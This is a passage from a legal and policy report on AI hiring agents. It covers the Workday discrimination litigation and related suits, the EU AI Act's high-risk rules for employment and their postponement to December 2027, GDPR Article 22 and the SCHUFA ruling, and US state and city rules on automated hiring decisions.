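No court has found that Workday's software discriminates or that Workday is its customers' agent. Lin has held only that Workday would be their agent if the plaintiffs' account is true. Nobody has established how many of the 15,000 people received scores from Workday's AI, how often recruiters followed the scores, or which scores amount to a refusal to recommend.

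A victory for Workday in March wouldn't settle these questions either. If Lin breaks up the collective because its members are too different, they could still bring separate claims, although few people would pay for an expert to analyse hiring software over a single job. If Workday persuades the court that its customers made all the decisions, rejected applicants would have a clearer reason to sue the customers.

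### Other suits over hiring software

In January 2026 a group of applicants sued another hiring software company, Eightfold AI, under a different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Weeds Out Older and Minority Job Applicants, Lawsuit Against Workday Claims*, the Act requires users of credit information to check that it is accurate, disclose it to the person concerned and correct disputed data. The applicants say that, without their knowledge, Eightfold collected their personal information from unverified sources and ranked them by their "likelihood of success".

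This approach avoids the hardest parts of Mobley's case. The applicants don't have to show that Eightfold's rankings favoured one group over another, so they don't need data on everyone else's age or race. But they must persuade the court that a law about credit reports covers rankings of job applicants. If they win, applicants might gain a right to see and correct the information behind their scores, but employers could still use a biased tool with accurate data.

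Arshon Harper took a third route in 2025 by suing an employer, the broadcaster Sirius XM, over rejections that Harper blamed on its hiring software. A plaintiff who sues one employer doesn't have to argue that the software vendor acted as its agent, and the hiring records are in one place. But such a suit can change only that employer's practices, while a judgment against Workday could affect thousands of companies.

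### Agents that reject, rank or schedule

Lin's rulings deal with scoring tools, but the same reasoning would also apply to an AI agent that handles applications. The table gives the likely result if higher courts accept her reasoning.

| What the AI agent does | Level | Is the vendor likely to be the employer's legal agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects nurses without a licence, under the employer's rule | Acts alone | No; it works like the spreadsheet |
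| Rejects applicants based on its own assessment | Acts alone | Yes |
| Ranks applicants for a recruiter | Recommends | Probably, if the recruiter sees the ranking |
| Books interviews with people a recruiter has chosen | Acts alone | No; it works like the email service |
| Books interviews with the applicants it ranked highest | Acts alone | Yes; it has decided whom to advance |

Whether screening software decides who is hired depends mainly on whose judgement it applies, and the amount of human sign-off doesn't settle the question. An agent can reject applicants without human review and not make its vendor liable, because the employer wrote the rule it follows. A vendor might still face a claim over an agent that only makes suggestions, if those suggestions rest on the agent's own assessment of who is suitable.

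Requiring a recruiter to approve every rejection might therefore do little to protect a vendor, unless the recruiter assesses the applicant before seeing the score.

Scheduling interviews can amount to screening candidates. If Oracle's hiring software for store managers invites its five top-ranked candidates before the manager has looked at the list, it has effectively rejected the sixth. A vendor could reduce this risk by having the manager choose whom to invite before any invitations go out.

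Agents built on language models will also make it harder to separate an employer's rule from a vendor's judgement. Suppose a recruiter tells an agent to find "energetic people with recent retail experience". The employer wrote the instruction, but the agent decides what counts as energetic, and it might favour younger people. Lin's examples don't resolve that case, or establish who is responsible when an employer builds its own agent with a vendor's tools.

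Under any of these arrangements, the employer can still be liable for its own hiring, even when the agency theory makes the software vendor a defendant too.

### Whether anyone has changed the defaults

No vendor or employer is known to have changed a default setting because of the case. UC Today's *Workday Faces Landmark Lawsuit Over AI Hiring Feature* reports that HR leaders are asking what the suit means for their use of Workday, but not that any have turned a feature off. The count of nearly 500 employers without a disputed feature isn't evidence of caution either, because there is no earlier count to compare it with and some of those employers may never have considered using one.

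Surveys suggest that automated rejection remains common. Sellers cites one by the careers site MyPerfectResume in which 73 per cent of employers said they used AI in hiring decisions, and half said their tools automatically rejected up to 50 per cent of applications before anyone reviewed them. "Up to 50 per cent" could mean very few applications, and some of the tools may only be rejecting people based on their answers to fixed questions.

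After Beeler's ruling, Maatman and colleagues, writing for the law firm Duane Morris, advised companies that use AI in hiring to run their bias tests under the direction of lawyers so that the results stay privileged. A company can follow that advice and still fix any bias it finds, but employers choosing a screening tool and applicants rejected by it would have less information about how it treats different groups.

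## What European and US state rules require of automated personnel decisions

In the United States, a court usually decides whether a hiring tool discriminates only after a rejected applicant has sued. The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties on companies that supply and use certain kinds of AI, even if no one has shown harm. Its employment duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027. Until then, employers in Europe mainly have to follow data protection and equality law. US rules vary by state, and some cities have their own.

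### Personnel actions on the high-risk list

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, and point 4 covers employment. Its first part, 4(a), deals with recruitment and selection, including targeting job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The second part, 4(b), covers AI used to:

- make decisions that affect the terms of work, promotion or dismissal
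- allocate tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits
- monitor or evaluate workers' performance and behaviour

The European Commission published its interpretation of this list in May 2026. Under its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool evaluates candidates if it appreciably influences who advances, even if it doesn't determine who gets the job. One example is software that labels applicants "high fit" or "low fit" for recruiters who are free to ignore the labels. The Commission classes it as high-risk because recruiters mainly work from its output.

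A use stays on the list even if a human must approve the agent's output. The list covers agents that rank applicants for a recruiter as well as agents that reject applicants on their own. In the part on managing workers, a "decision" includes one that a manager formally makes while relying heavily on the software.

### The exception for minor tasks

A system used for a listed purpose can still escape the high-risk category if it doesn't materially influence the outcome. Under Article 6(3), it must meet at least one of four conditions:

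- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- It prepares for an assessment.

None of these conditions helps if the system profiles people. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability or performance at work. Predicting which applicants will do well is profiling, but sorting them by the office they applied to isn't.

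Under the profiling rule, vendors can't claim the exception by calling a ranking "preparation" for a recruiter's decision, because the ranking evaluates each applicant from personal data. The rule also applies to profiling of recruiters. In another of the Commission's examples, software that looks for departures from a company's past hiring decisions would normally fit the third condition, but it loses the exception because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

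The provider, the company that supplies the system, decides for itself whether the exception applies. It must record its reasoning before selling the system and enter the system in an EU database. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the July amendments reduced the information required for that entry but kept the duty to register.

### Five agent actions

| Agent action | Likely result | What could change it |
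|---|---|---|
| Schedules an interview | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task | The agent also chooses whom to invite |
| Summarises a CV | Exempt if it only reorganises facts | The summary assesses the applicant |
| Ranks applicants | High-risk | Nothing, since ranking is profiling |
| Rejects applicants | High-risk | A fixed rule, involving no AI, does the rejecting |
| Allocates shifts | Depends on the criteria | The agent uses punctuality, ratings or similar data |

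The Commission exempts scheduling software that matches calendars, sends reminders and arranges sign language interpretation. But it treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose. Workday's Talent Acquisition Agent grades candidates and schedules interviews, so its scheduling probably wouldn't be exempt unless it worked independently of the grading.

CV summaries are harder to classify because the guidelines treat the closest examples differently. Software that organises the information in CVs into a searchable database is exempt, while software that builds competence profiles used for shortlisting is high-risk. The summary "Seven years as a ward nurse, licensed in Spain" belongs in the exempt category. "Strong clinical background but changes jobs often" belongs in the high-risk category because it evaluates the applicant. An agent built on a language model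 could write either sentence unless somebody restricts it, and even a purely factual summary can hurt an applicant by leaving out their best qualification.

The Commission exempts a tool that checks professional licences against an official register and passes any problem to a person. It doesn't discuss a tool that rejects the applicant automatically, and a provider would be unwise to rely on the exemption for one, because it would filter applications. A simple yes-or-no question on a form is probably outside the Act, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output.

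An agent can allocate shifts by availability, location or a required forklift permit without being high-risk, but it is high-risk if it gives the best shifts to workers with high ratings or fewer shifts to those who have declined offers. Oracle's scheduling agent, which considers qualifications, availability, labour rules and cost, seems not to be high-risk. Oracle's agents that recommend which absences to approve are more likely to be, because the Commission counts refusing a leave request as a decision about the terms of work.

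### How SAP classifies its agents

SAP accepts in its compliance brief that some of its own agents are high-risk, and it classifies them feature by feature. Most of those it has confirmed so far are in SuccessFactors, its HR software, where it says agents support candidate screening and ranking, performance evaluation and task allocation, all of which fall within point 4. SAP hasn't finished assessing its products and expects to find more high-risk agents.

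SAP doesn't name the agents. Its public catalogue lists an HR agent for performance reviews but none that screens applicants, so the brief must cover features that are outside the catalogue or not yet released. The performance agent shows why SAP has to assess each feature separately. Correcting the grammar of a review that a manager had finished would improve completed work and could be exempt, whereas proposing the rating would be evaluating the employee.

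SAP describes the exception slightly more generously than the Commission does. It says a feature may qualify if it "prepares information that does not determine an outcome" and doesn't replace human judgement. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a feature that makes a specific recommendation about a case can't count as preparatory, even if somebody else determines the outcome. This difference doesn't affect SAP's view that screening is high-risk, but it might affect its view of a borderline feature such as a CV summary.

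SAP warns that a customer can also make an otherwise exempt feature high-risk by using it in a regulated sector. The same could happen if an employer bought an agent to answer questions about training and then used the agent's records to decide promotions.

### Why most finance work falls outside

Annex III is a closed list that doesn't include posting journals or paying suppliers. An agent that accrues December's electricity costs or pays for 20 chairs doesn't evaluate anyone's work, credit or access to a job. A serious error could misstate a publicly traded company's accounts, but the Act leaves that risk to other laws.

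Some finance tasks come close to the line:

- **Choosing suppliers.** Comparing companies is outside the list, and so is comparing bids. Ranking individual freelancers by their ratings is inside it, because point 4 also covers access to self-employment.
- **Checking credit.** Assessing a corporate customer's balance sheet is outside. Assessing whether a private individual can afford to pay is generally high-risk under another part of Annex III.
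- **Checking expenses.** An agent that looks for false claims purely to protect the company's money is outside. If managers also use its findings in appraisals, it is monitoring employees' behaviour.
- **Calculating pay.** Applying an agreed salary and tax rate evaluates nobody. Adjusting pay by performance ratings does.

If a company used AI to score each person who reviews an invoice agent's work on how many of the agent's errors they caught, it would be monitoring workers' performance, so the scoring system could be high-risk.

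### Duties on the provider and the deployer

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, document how it works and have it assessed before sale. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also requires the provider to supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, how it performs for specific groups of people. Those instructions could give buyers some of the error figures that vendors of HR agents don't currently publish.

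The system must automatically record events so that people can trace what it did. Providers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The employer, which the Act calls the deployer, has a similar duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Workday's data source for agents' inputs and outputs covers only 30 days.

Employers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it. Before using a high-risk system at work, they must tell the affected workers and their representatives, according to the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. Job applicants aren't yet workers, but employers have a separate duty to inform people when they use the system to help make decisions about them.

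The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out what the person overseeing the system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret that output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its result
- intervene or stop it safely

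The article requires oversight to match the risk and the system's autonomy, but it doesn't require a person to approve each decision beforehand. An agent that acts alone could therefore comply if somebody monitored it closely and could reverse what it did. Only systems that identify people biometrically need two people to confirm a result.

SAP says the approval steps already in its software enforce this oversight. These steps let a manager refuse a result, but they don't show when the agent tends to be wrong or which applicants it never put forward. Managers might also fail to use their power to override, since people in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues mostly followed biased recommendations.

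### What applies now and what was postponed

The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July. It delayed the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Those sections contain the classification rules and the duties on providers and deployers, including logging, oversight and notice to workers.

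Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system placed on the EU market before 2 December 2027 will have to comply only if it is substantially modified after that date. A screening agent sold in 2026 could therefore remain exempt for years if its vendor made no substantial changes to it. But vendors often update agents, and they are likely to disagree with regulators about which updates are substantial.

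Three sets of rules in the Act already affect employers:

- **Emotion recognition.** The EU has banned it in workplaces since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. The ban covers systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a person's face or voice.
- **Transparency.** Since 2 August 2026, people have had to be told when they are dealing with an AI system, which could include a chatbot that answers applicants.
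- **Training.** Providers and deployers must take steps to help their staff understand AI. The July amendments removed the requirement to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

Technical standards are well behind schedule. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised, can presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* identifies it as EN 18286:2026, in force since 14 October. The logging standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, is still a draft.

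The classification guidelines are also a draft. The Commission took comments until 23 July 2026 and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). They won't be binding, but regulators will use them as a starting point, so a provider that disagrees with them should keep a written explanation.

### When a score is the decision

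The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When an employer relies on the contract or on consent, the applicant can give their own view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. European privacy regulators accept in their guidance that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job might need software to remove the irrelevant ones. That argument would be much harder to make with 90 applications.

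On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to argue that Article 22 doesn't apply as long as a person makes the final choice. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision.

The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted, because the applicant would then have to seek an explanation from the bank, which didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

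Workday makes a similar argument when it says that its customers decide whom to hire. SCHUFA was about credit, and the Court of Justice is not known to have applied it to a hiring agent. But the reasoning fits a recruiter who opens only the 50 applications that an agent ranked highest out of 900. It fits less well if the recruiter reads all 900 and often disagrees with the agent.

SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, whereas an HR software vendor usually processes applicants' data on the employer's behalf. A court might therefore hold the employer responsible for the automated decision, even though the vendor designed the scoring.

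The July amendments don't change Article 22 of the GDPR. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) lists the three laws it amends in its title, and the GDPR isn't one of them. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would rewrite the right in Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. It would also specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make it easier for an employer to let an agent reject applicants on its own. The proposal isn't known to have become law, and it wouldn't directly overturn SCHUFA, which concerns what counts as a decision rather than when one is allowed.

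### Whether the delay leaves applicants exposed

The best argument for the delay is that companies didn't know exactly what to build. The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification by 2 February 2026. The draft came out on 19 May, 11 weeks before the duties were due to start, and no harmonised standard was ready. A vendor might have paid for an assessment of its screening agent in July and had to repeat much of it once the standards appeared. Large vendors could probably afford that, but smaller ones might have left the market.

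William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that companies got the detailed guidance they had asked for in the same week that the deadlines moved. That reduced uncertainty and gave them about a year and a half from the draft's publication to prepare.

The delay leaves applicants less protected, because for 16 more months the AI Act won't require anyone to test a screening agent for bias or keep logs that would show how it treated a particular person. Article 22 and European equality law still apply, but both work best for people who already suspect that software rejected them, and most applicants have no reason to. The exemption for older systems makes this worse by giving vendors a reason to sell an agent before December 2027 and change it as little as possible afterwards.

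The case for delay is convincing for accuracy testing and formal assessments, which depend on technical standards. It is weak for notice, because an employer doesn't need a European standard to tell staff that software will score their performance or applicants that an agent will rank them. The EU could have kept the notice duties on the original date and postponed the rest. Member states can still do something similar for workers, since the Act lets them keep or adopt rules that protect workers better.

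### California's two sets of regulations

California has two sets of 2025 regulations that cover automated hiring, and they treat human involvement differently.

California's Civil Rights Council issued the first set of rules, which took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply the state's discrimination law to any computational process that makes an employment decision or helps a person make one, so they cover an agent that only makes recommendations. Employers must keep the related data for four years, and a court can consider whether an employer tested for bias and how good the tests were. This complicates the advice to keep bias tests privileged, because an employer that wants credit for its tests will probably have to disclose them.

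The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote the second set. Larger businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions, including hiring, pay and dismissal, must comply by 1 January 2027. These rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, the business needs a person who:

- knows how to interpret the output
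- reviews it along with other relevant information
- has the authority to change the decision

A recruiter who clicks "approve" on a list of rejections without opening the applications would fail the second condition. A covered business has to give notice before using the technology, explain on request how it reached a decision, and let people opt out unless an exception applies, such as when the business lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

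### Illinois, Colorado and New York City

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect on 1 January 2026. Employers may not use AI in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and they may not use zip codes as a proxy for one. They must also notify employees that they use AI for these purposes. The notice rule covers recruitment but mentions only employees, which leaves some doubt about whether employers must notify applicants. An older Illinois law requires employers to explain the AI and get an applicant's consent before using it to analyse a video interview. Employers that rely solely on that analysis to choose people for in-person interviews must report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state.

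Colorado's legislature passed a much broader law in 2024. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI and to assess their systems' impact. The state postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 and focuses on informing people. Employers must give notice when automated technology materially influences a hiring decision. A rejected applicant can get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review. The revision removed most of the duties meant to find bias before anyone was rejected, which were the part of the 2024 law closest to the EU's approach.

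Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, the employer has published a summary of the audit, and candidates in the city have had ten business days' notice. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer could publish poor results and keep using the tool, although it might then face a discrimination claim. The audit doesn't cover age, so it wouldn't answer the main question in *Mobley*.

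The city's rules also define these tools narrowly. A score counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their use of a tool meets that test, and enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

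### Levels of agent action each rule permits

Only Article 22 of the GDPR bans an agent by default from rejecting an applicant on its own. The other rules allow it under certain conditions, and several apply the same conditions to an agent that only makes recommendations. Requiring a recruiter's approval therefore helps an employer most under Article 22 and California's privacy rules, and only if the recruiter really considers each applicant.

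| Rule | Recommend | Act after approval | Act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from 2 December 2027) | Allowed, with all high-risk duties | Allowed, with the same duties | Allowed, with the same duties, if a person can monitor, override and stop the agent |
| GDPR Article 22 | Allowed, but a score may count as the decision if the employer draws strongly on it | Allowed if the approver genuinely considers the case | Banned unless necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent |
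| California civil rights rules | Allowed if not discriminatory; keep data for four years | Same | Same |
| California privacy rules (compliance by 1 January 2027) | Outside the rules if the reviewer meets all three conditions | Same | Allowed with notice, an explanation on request, and an opt-out or an exception |
| Illinois | Allowed with notice if the effect isn't discriminatory | Same | Same, plus reporting when video analysis alone selects people for interview |
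| Colorado (from 1 January 2027) | Allowed; notice and explanation required if the output materially influences the decision | Same | Allowed with notice, explanation and human review on request |
| New York City | Allowed; audit and notice required if the score outweighs other factors | Same | Allowed after an audit and notice |
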